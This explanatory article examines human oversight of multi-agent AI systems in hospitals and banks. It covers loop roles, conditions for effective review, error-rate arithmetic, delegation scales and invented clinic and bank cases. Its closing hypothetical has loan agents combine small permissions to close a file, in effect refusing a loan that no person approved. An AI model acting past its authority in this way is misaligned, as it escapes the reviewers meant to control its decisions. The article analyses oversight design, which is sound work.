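# Human oversight of multi-agent AI decisions in healthcare and finance: how much can safely be delegated

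## AI agents in hospitals and banks, and the people who check them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can check, correct or stop what an AI system does. Medicine and finance have long practised it with simpler software. For example, a pharmacist reads a warning from a prescribing program, or a loan officer approves a loan despite a poor credit score. Hospitals, insurers and banks are now beginning to use AI agents, programs that can carry out many steps of a task and sometimes complete it. Often several agents work on the same case. The institutions usually promise that a person stays in control, but how much control that person has depends a good deal on when they step in and what they are shown.

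### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM on its own stops after answering a question, whereas an agent acts, observes the effect and uses that feedback to choose its next action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in roughly this way and divides it into two parts, the model and a "harness". The harness is ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls outside tools such as a database, and tracks the task's progress.

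An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model plans steps, uses tools and acts towards a goal. For example, the goal might be to find out whether a patient's kidneys can cope with a certain drug. The model proposes looking up the latest blood test, and the software around it, called the harness, queries the record and returns the result. The test is two years old, so the model proposes a new one. This cycle repeats until the task is finished, without a person directing each step.

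Earlier medical AI that handles images and text can interpret a scan and write a report. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agentic system that may also fetch the patient's record and the relevant guideline, call a second program to outline the lesion, and combine all of it.

Firms now apply the label "agentic" even to old rule-based workflows with little autonomy, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Mills considers a system agentic if it decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. Many products on sale would fail this test, so counts of hospitals or banks that "have agents" may be too high.

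### Orchestrators and handoffs

A multi-agent system consists of several LLM agents that divide a task, pass results to one another or check one another. The orchestrator is the agent that splits the overall goal into smaller jobs, sends each to a specialised agent, collects the results and decides what to do next, including whether to send something back.

Hospital work suits multi-agent systems because people already divide it. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026), a proposed architecture for hospital AI, splits a patient's journey into stages such as intake, triage, diagnostics, documentation, authorisation and discharge, each of which an agent could handle. *From Single Chatbots to Governed Agent Ecosystems* (2026) describes systems that instead divide work by function, among a planner, an executor, a critic and a tool-caller. These agents exchange work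 through shared memory or a message bus, which carries messages between programs.

These channels carry mostly text and structured data, such as a summary, a list of medicines, or a score with a reason attached. An agent late in the chain works only from what the earlier agents sent, unless the designers gave it access to the source.

A chain of agents can end in a prediction or a recommendation instead of an action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) strictly distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In lending, "a 9% chance of default" is a prediction and "refuse" is a recommendation. The bank makes the decision when a person or system with the authority to refuse the loan does so, and executes it when the letter goes out. A person can check the process between any two of these stages. The book also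 recommends logging every handoff between agents, so that an investigator can trace an action back to the original data.

### In, on and over the loop

The usual vocabulary for the person's position refers to the agent's cycle of acting and observing as "the loop".

A human is in the loop when they must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a physician may have to sign every prescription before the pharmacy receives it.

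With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, a bank's software blocks suspicious card payments within seconds, and an analyst reviewing the blocks releases a payment that looks like a family's holiday spending.

A human over the loop sets goals and limits and reviews results in aggregate, not case by case. For example, a credit committee might set the largest loan that the software may grant, then review defaults and refusals once a month.

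The reviewer is the person who checks, approves or overturns what the agents produce. Institutions can mix the arrangements, and Mills adds a common hybrid called review by exception, in which the system completes routine cases and a person sees only the unusual ones. Some scales are finer, such as Mills's own, which has five roles from operator to observer. None of these arrangements comes with the software. Ardic (2026), reviewing clinical agents, calls human oversight a safeguard for deployment and not a capability of the agent, so the hospital has to build and staff it.

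Mills points out that when a bank already assesses loan applications automatically, adding a better AI model to that process does not change the human role. He distinguishes this automation from autonomy. A bank may therefore start with nobody reviewing most applications, while a clinic usually starts with a physician who sees every patient.

### A clinic and a bank

Two invented cases show where people could fit.

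In the clinic, a 67-year-old woman reports burning when she urinates. A history agent questions her on a tablet, reads her record and writes a summary that lists her medicines, including the blood thinner warfarin. A diagnosis agent proposes a bladder infection and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. An interaction agent, which has no contact with the patient and relies on the list, returns a warning that combining the antibiotic with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. The orchestrator sends the case back to the diagnosis agent, which proposes nitrofurantoin instead. The interaction agent returns no warning for this drug, and an ordering agent drafts the prescription.

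In the bank, a self-employed electrician asks for a £12,000 loan to buy a van. A document agent collects his bank statements, tax return and proof of identity, and extracts his monthly income and existing debts. A scoring agent runs these figures through a credit-risk model, which estimates his chance of default at 9%, just above the bank's limit of 8%. A fraud agent checks for forged documents and a stolen identity and finds neither. A letter agent drafts a refusal that gives irregular income as the reason.

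| Point in the process | Who could step in at the clinic | Who could step in at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent has gathered the facts | A nurse reads the summary back to the patient and corrects it | A clerk compares the extracted income with the statements |
| An agent has made the main judgement | A physician examines the patient and keeps or replaces the diagnosis | An underwriter reads the file and keeps or changes the recommendation |
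| Another agent has run its check | A pharmacist looks at the warning and at how the orchestrator resolved it | A fraud analyst clears a flag or telephones the applicant |
| The draft is ready | The physician signs, edits or rejects the order | A loan officer sends, rewrites or holds the letter |
| The action has gone out | The dispensing pharmacist holds the drug | A second officer reopens the refusal when the applicant complains |
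| Many cases have accumulated | A safety committee reviews errors and narrows what the agents may handle | A credit committee reviews defaults and refusals and moves the limit |

A person is in the loop if the case cannot continue until they act in one of the first four rows, and on the loop if they can act there but the agents continue without waiting. The two committees are over the loop. When an institution says it keeps a human in the loop, it often means only the fourth row, where someone signs the draft. The first warfarin warning occurs before that step, so unless the designers chose to display it, the physician sees an order for nitrofurantoin with no warning attached.

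### How far hospitals and banks have got

The clinic is well ahead of present practice. McHugh and Higley (2026), in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, put the share of health systems that have deployed agentic AI at only 3%. Both work for a consultancy, and the number is best read as an order of magnitude. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey that found 81% adoption among physicians, but that figure covers AI of any kind, not just agents.

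The products sold to hospitals as "agents" mostly handle paperwork. For example, Oracle Health's Clinical AI Agent for nurses offers voice search, patient summaries and bedside charting (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*). According to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, developers turn them into products for tasks with immediate value and limited liability, such as note-taking and triage, and not for autonomous diagnosis.

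Systems closer to the invented clinic exist mainly in research. Fan and colleagues screened 1,649 records from January 2022 to July 2026 and provisionally included 557 studies of medical agents. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small panels of experts, and there were few trials in routine care. Ardic reached much the same conclusion in November 2026. Good results on stored cases do not show how a prototype would handle a patient who forgets to mention a drug.

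According to a report from Imprivata, which sells identity and access software to hospitals, 88% of healthcare organisations are preparing for autonomous agents and 72% already have unapproved AI in place (Pennic, 2026, *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*). The 88% figure measures preparation, not use, and Imprivata sells the remedy its report recommends. Some buyers are still holding back. In October 2026, technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere told Bruce (2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*) which uses they continue to refuse.

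Finance is further along, though it is hard to say by how much. The best-documented figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the 352 financial firms it surveyed, 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% beyond the pilot stage. Adoption was 57% among financial technology companies and 45% among traditional institutions. These figures may be too high, because the firms volunteered and rated themselves, and small firms and AI enthusiasts were probably over-represented. But the answers date from October 2025 to January 2026, and adoption has had most of a year to grow since.

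Other surveys give different figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that about half of banks are piloting agents. Marous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, found that nearly every institution in his survey was doing something with agents but only a small fraction had any in production. Much of the disagreement is probably over whether a pilot counts as a deployment and whether a scripted workflow counts as an agent. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism towards banks' adoption claims because the industry has no clear definition to judge them by.

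AI agents are nevertheless already in use, mostly in the back office. The American bank BNY runs hundreds of what it calls digital employees, CIO Dive reports. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes their work at BNY and the Singaporean bank DBS. For example, when a fund manager in Hong Kong emails BNY in the middle of the New York night about a transfer that has not settled, an agent can read the message and pull the records. Neither bank lets its agents act without limits. Some British firms told Mills that they already run multi-agent systems across internal processes, though he judges that most deployments remain limited in scope and under human oversight.

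The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 57% of the firms it surveyed use or are piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit-risk modelling, both of which are steps in the invented bank. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and lenders were using narrow statistical models for both jobs long before LLMs. A chain of LLM agents that handles a loan from documents to letter is a plausible next step, but on this evidence it is not yet the norm.

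### Why mistakes here weigh more

An AI agent's wrong order in a clinic can cause a bleed that no later correction undoes. The refusal the electrician received can be reversed, but he may lose a season's work first. Mills expects firms to automate more where an action is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls to decisions about whether to extend credit, pay a claim or uphold a complaint. He also warns that good average performance does not guarantee reliability in the cases that matter most to customers. Banks seem to share this caution. KPMG (2026) found that they prioritise human oversight and tighter guardrails, especially for high-risk and customer-facing agents.

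The people affected are also poorly placed to notice a mistake. The woman in the clinic cannot tell a sound prescription from a dangerous one. The electrician sees a letter with a stated reason, but not the income figure that the document agent extracted, so he cannot report that it is wrong. Someone inside the institution therefore has to find the kind of fault that, with many products, a customer would find.

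By law, clinicians owe their patients a duty of care and lenders owe duties to the people they assess. These duties still apply when software prepares the decision.

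## When human oversight is effective and when it is only nominal

The duties of clinicians and lenders do not specify what a reviewer must be able to do for the review to protect anyone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring an AI system and intervening when something is wrong, and counts it as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Oversight is only nominal if a reviewer signs the outputs but patients or borrowers are no safer as a result.

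### What a reviewer needs

Harm often comes to light late, so a bank or hospital needs a way to judge whether a reviewer's role is effective before anything goes wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reviewer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Suppose the electrician whose loan was refused has two bank accounts, but the document agent read only one. With the income from both, the scoring agent would have put his chance of default at 6%, within the bank's 8% limit, so the refusal is a mistake. The loan officer who must approve the refusal letter before it goes out sees only that letter.

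Causal power means the reviewer can change the system or its effects. The officer has it because she can hold the letter. She would lack it if her "hold" button only added a note to the file and the letter still went out. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a pseudo-option, and their example is a stop button that does not work.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. This condition fails here because the letter leaves out the income figure and the second account, and the reason it gives, irregular income, is plausible for a self-employed man. A list of the man's accounts beside the extracted income would probably have given the officer enough information.

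Self-control means that the reviewer can decide on an action and carry it through, which requires clear thinking and sustained attention. A reviewer who sees only the letter can still have self-control, but might lose it after reviewing three hundred nearly identical letters in an afternoon.

A reviewer has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. The officer may well want this, but a bonus for every letter she clears would work against it, and so might a rule that she must write a report each time she overrides the system. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may let an output stand if they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it.

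Three of the conditions can therefore hold while the review achieves nothing, because the officer is free to stop any letter but cannot tell which one to stop.

Giving the officer more documents may not help. Gaube and colleagues divide the monitoring half of the job into three steps: the relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. If the bank attaches sixty pages of statements, the second account is available but easy to miss. If the officer notices it but assumes it belongs to the man's wife, she still approves the refusal. To intervene, she also needs the authority and skill to act, and acting must be feasible. Reopening a file that takes forty minutes is hardly feasible for someone with three minutes per letter.

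Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that gives a similar list for medicine: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. The commentary lists time as a separate condition, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens the other conditions. It omits the overseer's intentions, which seems a mistake wherever an employer rewards speed.

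The conditions also affect one another. In an experiment involving a drone crash, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. If loan officers react in the same way, a bank that routinely ignores their objections may also leave them understanding the files less well.

### Two tests of success

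Oversight can be more or less effective, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective it must be in a given setting. One way to find out is to compare results, and Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) offer two possible standards for doing so in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Oversight passes the AI-alone test if the person and the AI together do better than the AI would by itself. It passes the unaided-human test if they do no worse than the person would without the AI.

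Their own data show that the tests can give different results. Physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in stages. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians using it were right about 81% of the time, so the pair failed the AI-alone test. When the AI was always wrong, the physicians using it were still right 58% of the time. The pair then easily passed the AI-alone test but failed the unaided-human test, because physicians listening without the AI did better.

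Such splits should be common, because the pair passes exactly one of the tests whenever its accuracy falls between the AI's and the unaided person's. In those cases, a hospital that picks its test after seeing the results can always report a success. Passing both tests is close to what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where the pair outperforms both the AI alone and the person alone. They also accept more modest forms of effective oversight, such as a person taking over when the AI reaches the limit of its competence.

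The right test of human oversight depends on the alternative. A hospital deciding whether to introduce an AI tool should ask whether its physicians will do worse with it than without it. A bank deciding whether it still needs a reviewer should ask whether the reviewer improves on the AI alone. On the second question, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and two co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that once an AI reliably outperforms people at a task, adding a person tends to make the results worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they rely partly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Pairing people with AI improved results where the people had been better than the AI and worsened them where the AI had been better. A review of 52 clinical studies found that physician-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone.

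Most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges, and two of its four authors have financial interests in medical AI. But *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also reports that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems can outperform people who have access to the same systems, though it cautions that these tasks cover only part of clinical practice.

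### The arithmetic of review

Adding a reviewer can make results worse, because reviewers change correct outputs as well as incorrect ones.

Let *e* be the AI's error rate. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The errors left after review are the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *d*), plus the correct ones that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*:

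error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps only if this is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to:

*e* · *d* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

The left side is the errors the reviewer removes and the right side is the errors the reviewer adds.

If an AI gets 2% of 10,000 loan decisions wrong, it makes 200 errors and 9,800 correct decisions. A reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions adds 98 errors, and so must catch 98 of the AI's 200 errors, or 49%, to keep the error rate from rising. At a catch rate of 15.8%, a figure from research on how clinicians respond to AI advice, the reviewer would catch about 32 errors and miss 168. With the 98 new errors, the total would be 266, raising the error rate from 2% to about 2.7%.

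The same reviewer is useful when the AI is much less accurate. If the AI gets 20% of 10,000 decisions wrong, it makes 2,000 errors. The reviewer corrects 316 of these but changes 80 correct decisions to incorrect ones, so the error rate falls to 17.6%.

The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, always with *f* = 1% and *d* = 15.8%. The unaided-human test assumes a person who would get 10% of cases wrong without the AI.

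| AI's error rate | Catch rate needed to break even | Error rate after review | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than the unaided person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 17.6% | Yes | No |
| 10% | 9% | 9.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 19% | 5.2% | No | Yes |
| 2% | 49% | 2.7% | No | Yes |
| 1% | 99% | 1.8% | No | Yes |

This reviewer stops being useful when the AI's error rate drops below *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 6%. If a bank upgrades its model but keeps the same review process, the review could therefore start to do more harm than good. Even a reviewer who catches every error but spoils 1% of the correct outputs does net harm once the AI errs in fewer than about 1% of cases.

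The most important assumption in this calculation is that all errors are equally harmful, which is rarely true. In the 2% example, the reviewer removes 32 errors and adds 98, so review is still worthwhile if the average error it catches is more than about three times as harmful as the average error it introduces. For example, a pharmacist's review is worthwhile if it prevents one serious bleed but leaves three patients with a slightly less convenient antibiotic.

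The formula also treats *d* and *f* as fixed when the AI improves. But people watch a reliable system less closely, according to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, so the catch rate probably falls. The false override rate may fall too, since people who trust a system change fewer of its outputs. Which effect is larger has to be measured in each setting. That is harder in lending than in medicine because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank seldom learns which refusals were wrong.

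Michigan's use of software called MIDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims is an example from the high-error end of the table. At first, the system accused people and began to seize their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, and that 44% were wrong even when a person had reviewed the case. Review very likely reduced errors, but the gap may not show by how much, because the two groups of cases may have differed.

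### "A qualified person reviews every output"

Institutions often argue that their systems are safe because a qualified person reviews every output. Official advice encourages this argument. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association, in its August 2026 framework, also insists that humans stay in the loop.

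The argument needs more premises than it appears to:

1. A qualified person really examines every output.
2. That person can tell a wrong output from a right one.
3. When they find a wrong output, they correct it.
4. They seldom change a right one.
5. The errors that remain are few and mild enough for the system to count as safe.

It is already doubtful that someone really examines every output. The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that clinicians in the loop are often unavailable, ineffective or both, as Michigan Law reports. He blames rushed care, and according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he finds it most common in poorly funded settings. Hospitals in those settings might also be the most tempted to buy AI. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, contends that review often turns into cursory, symbolic approval.

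A reviewer who checks an AI's output may still miss its errors. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to guarantee the safety of AI, and they propose designs to support it. Toro-Tobon adds that the clinicians concerned are already caring for patients at the limits of their time and attention. A reviewer's qualifications may also not extend to the program itself. An endocrinologist, for example, is qualified to judge thyroids but may not know where a particular program tends to fail.

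A reviewer who makes more mistakes than an AI system overall can still catch many of its errors if the two go wrong on different cases. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch automated systems' mistakes. Critics therefore overstate the problem when they say, as they sometimes do, that people cannot sensibly oversee a system built to outperform them. Whether oversight is effective depends on the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches, which a medical licence does not show.

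A reviewer who spots an AI error may still not correct it. In Toro-Tobon's example, an endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy, and she may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the AI is right. She may therefore find it safer for herself to accept the flag, even when she is fairly confident it is wrong.

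The premise that reviewers seldom change correct outputs is also doubtful. Emanuel and his co-authors point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject find this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Expert reviewers may therefore catch more errors but also override more correct outputs, so a better-qualified reviewer is not necessarily safer.

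The last claim, that the remaining errors are tolerable, does not follow from the other four. A reviewer who leaves 99% of correct outputs alone surely "seldom" changes them, yet in the 2% example such a reviewer increased the number of errors. To call the system safe, a hospital would have to measure the errors that get through review and compare them with a limit it set beforehand. Price proposes giving clinicians clear and limited roles for now and, in the longer term, evaluating medical AI as something that can work without constant supervision.

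### What review does besides catching errors

The best reply to these objections is that human oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person in the loop, and correcting errors is only one of them. A person can give reasons for a decision, which makes it easier to accept or contest. Some people believe that dignity requires significant decisions about someone's life to come from another human being. A person can also answer for the outcome or slow the process down. The electrician might reasonably want someone at the bank to hear him out, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than that person does.

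In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) faults Emanuel and his co-authors for neglecting what physicians offer beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Wachter also criticizes relying on clinicians' vigilance, but the two positions are compatible, because physicians can be poor at catching a machine's rare errors and still be valuable for other reasons.

The reply justifies human involvement, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the system is safe. A refusal may still be wrong even if a courteous person explains it. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that these purposes can conflict with accuracy. Keeping doctors in the loop to protect their jobs, for example, would not be worthwhile if their presence injured more patients.

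Nominal review also serves these other purposes badly. The loan officer who saw only the letter cannot tell the electrician why the bank refused him. She can repeat the phrase about irregular income, but that would be rationalising a decision she did not understand. She also cannot fairly answer for the decision. Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, self-control and epistemic access, meaning the relevant knowledge, which she lacked. Crootof and colleagues use the term "liability sponge", borrowed from Elish and Hwang, for a person who absorbs the blame for an outcome they had no real ability to change. If that person's presence also shields the company that designed or bought the system, the person is a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

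Dignity and the right to contest a decision also don't always require a person to approve every case in advance. If the electrician complains, an officer who can see both bank accounts and has the authority to grant the loan can give him a real hearing. The officer who approved his letter was in the loop but could not give him one.

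## Degrees of delegation, from advice to independent action

An action is delegated when a system may carry it out without a person authorising that particular case. A hospital or bank that does not require approval for every case has to decide which actions to delegate to its agents. Delegation applies to one action in one workflow, not to a whole product. For example, Utah is testing Doctronic, an AI system that helps renew existing prescriptions. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request, so nobody has yet delegated the renewals. Removing that step would delegate them, even if the software stayed the same.

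*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The degree of delegation can also differ between patients in the same clinic. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI handle some cases alone and only support the clinician on others, according to criteria the hospital defines.

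### A five-level clinical scale

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) grades clinical AI on five levels. The examples here apply the levels to the woman with the bladder infection.

- **Informational support (A0):** the system displays her latest kidney test.
- **Advisory decision support (A1):** it suggests nitrofurantoin.
- **Human-confirmed execution (A2):** it prepares the order, and a physician releases it.
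- **Bounded delegated action (A3):** it sends the order itself, within limits such as "uncomplicated infections only".
- **Adaptive autonomous management (A4):** it runs her warfarin treatment for months, ordering tests and changing the dose and the plan as results come in.

The level of delegation depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the system influences the decision, how far its actions reach in time and how much its scope can adapt.

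Liu and Liu stress two boundaries. One, the action-enablement boundary, lies between advice and human-confirmed execution, where the system starts to prepare actions that are ready to run. A physician who receives only advice must still write the order, and may notice while entering the dose that it doesn't suit the patient's kidneys. If the system has prepared the order, she only has to click. Liu and Liu require her authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) describes an agent that would prepare low-risk packages of work for a clinician to review, with deliberate friction at high-risk points.

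The delegation boundary lies between human-confirmed execution and bounded delegated action. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) also places its critical transition between advice and delegated execution. Beyond this boundary, the system can act without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. For example, a physician who signs a treatment protocol in January approves a type of case, and in June the system may apply the protocol to a patient she has never met. A mistake by the agents is then enough to cause a harmful order unless someone intervenes in time, whereas before the boundary a physician would also have to miss the mistake.

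Letting a system act without human review can reduce errors if the reviewer was introducing more errors than she corrected. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that advice or human-confirmed execution may remain the right level. Their scale is a proposal, and they call for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same action the same way.

### Grading a whole service or a single function

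Four British regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority, form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) sorts entire AI services into five tiers. A tool does one thing on request, such as summarising a document. An assistant plans a few steps and proposes the next one, but leaves the user to carry it out. An operator completes a bounded workflow, such as an expense claim, once the user has authorised it. A collaborator starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, but needs approval for high-impact decisions. An autonomous actor makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

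The DRCF's tiers take account of initiative, memory and task length, and therefore how much an agent can do between contacts with a person. The clinical scale's levels depend on none of these. But the DRCF's tiers do not clearly mark the delegation boundary. One operator might show the user the finished expense claim before submitting it, while another submits it straight away. Liu and Liu would put these on different levels, but the DRCF counts both as operators because the user authorised the workflow.

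A much older scheme grades a system's functions separately instead of giving the whole system one grade. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) identified four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different extent: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. The electrician's bank automates the first three and keeps a person only for the last, when the loan officer releases the letter. The missed bank account was an error in the first function, which the clinical scale would class as mere informational support. Separate grades show that the bank fully automated this step, on which all the others depended.

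The four functions fit a chain of agents less well, because the agents may gather, decide and act dozens of times in a single case. The scheme also doesn't cover whether a mistake would matter, and it may not predict how the people involved will behave. In a reply to Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning discuss his suggestion that such models may not describe operators in complex systems.

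Each scheme leaves out something a hospital needs to know, so a single label for a product is of little use. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about clinical robots and recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without input, and who approves high-risk actions and remains accountable.

### Matching oversight to risk

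Two actions at the same level of autonomy can differ greatly in the harm they might do. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026) compares an administrative summary for staff with an explanation that patients read before consenting to a trial. A mistake in the explanation matters more, even if equally autonomous tools wrote both texts.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, offer a rule for choosing the form of oversight. An institution first rates the model's influence, meaning how much weight its output carries compared with other evidence. It then rates the consequence of an error, taking into account how severe the harm would be, how probable it is and how easily someone could detect the error beforehand. The two ratings together give a level of risk, and it does not matter which of them is the higher:

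| Level of risk | Ratings of influence and consequence |
|---|---|
| High | Both are high |
| Medium-high | One is high and the other medium |
| Medium | Both are medium, or one is high and the other low |
| Low-medium | One is medium and the other low |
| Low | Both are low |

High risk calls for a "human in command", who makes the decision with the AI's support and can pause its use. Medium to medium-high risk calls for a human in the loop, and low to medium risk for a human on the loop. For example, Kandikatla and Radeljić rate appointment scheduling as medium influence and low consequence, so staff need only monitor it.

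The rule is ambiguous where it matters most, in the choice between confirmed and delegated action. Medium risk falls into two of the ranges, so a hospital could either require approval of each case or let the system act under supervision. Kandikatla and Radeljić also treat lending inconsistently. Their worked example rates loan approval high on both scales and puts a human in command, but elsewhere they say that credit approval typically needs a human in the loop. This inconsistency is less serious because a person decides each loan either way.

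Oversight can change a model's influence rating. If a loan officer reads the whole file and treats the AI's score as a minor factor, the model's influence falls from high to low and the risk falls from high to medium. The bank may then conclude that monitoring is enough and stop having officers read the files, which makes the model's influence high again. To avoid this, the bank should rate the influence the model would have without a reviewer.

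The rule also does not directly account for whether anyone can undo the action. Liu and Liu's *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026), which concerns AI that acts physically on patients, would limit a system's authority according to how recoverable its failures are. People must be able to detect and interrupt a failure, reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and contain its consequences. Competence alone would not justify giving the system more authority. The idea applies to software too, since a wrong prescription is harder to undo than a wrong loan refusal. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) recommends placing human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions rather than adding it as a nominal final review.

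### Three hard cases

Suppose the clinic's ordering agent sends every prescription after ten minutes unless the physician cancels it. This is bounded delegated action with a human on the loop, though the hospital might call it a human in the loop because she can stop any order. If she is busy with another patient, the order goes out without her having seen it, and her silence is not explicit authorisation. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that, under a draft law Utah published in November 2026, an output that proceeds unless the clinician stops it has not had meaningful review.

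Let *s* be the share of orders that the physician examines within the ten-minute limit, and assume these are a random sample. Review then removes *s* · *e* · *d* errors per order and adds *s* · (1 − *e*) · *f*. The limit scales both terms by *s*, so it changes the size of review's net effect but not whether review helps. If she examines 60% of orders and catches half of the errors in them, she catches 30% of all errors.

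The hospital could reverse the default, so that an order lapses unless she approves it within ten minutes. This would be human-confirmed execution, and her absence would delay the prescription rather than let it through unreviewed. For a patient with a fast-moving infection, the delay could be the greater danger, so a hospital might have good reason to prefer the veto. If it does, it should judge the agents as a system that prescribes by itself.

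Now suppose the physician must sign every order, but the history agent leaves warfarin out of its summary. The interaction agent therefore finds no conflict with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The physician sees a sensible antibiotic for a bladder infection and signs. The omission in effect settled the decision, even though summarising is at the lowest level of both the clinical scale and the DRCF's. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) similarly counts organising a patient's data over time among the low-risk tasks that agents may do automatically.

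The scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues at least shows that the clinic has automated information gathering. Kandikatla and Radeljić's rule is better because it also covers the summary's influence and consequence, which are both high when a prescription depends on it. Their remedy, a human in command, still fails if she knows only what the summary contains. Liu and Liu's requirement of informed authorisation is more useful, provided that "informed" does not mean knowing every fact. Otherwise, a doctor who relied on a colleague's handover notes could never authorise anything. A workable standard is that someone checks, against the source, the facts that could reverse the decision. In the clinic, a nurse could read the list of medicines back to the patient.

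In the last case, the bank gives its agents several small permissions. They can request missing documents, set a deadline for the reply and close any file that is still incomplete when the deadline passes. The electrician spends two weeks working away from home and misses the request. The agents close his file, so he gets no loan, although none of them had permission to refuse one. They never wrote a refusal letter, so the loan officer had nothing to approve.

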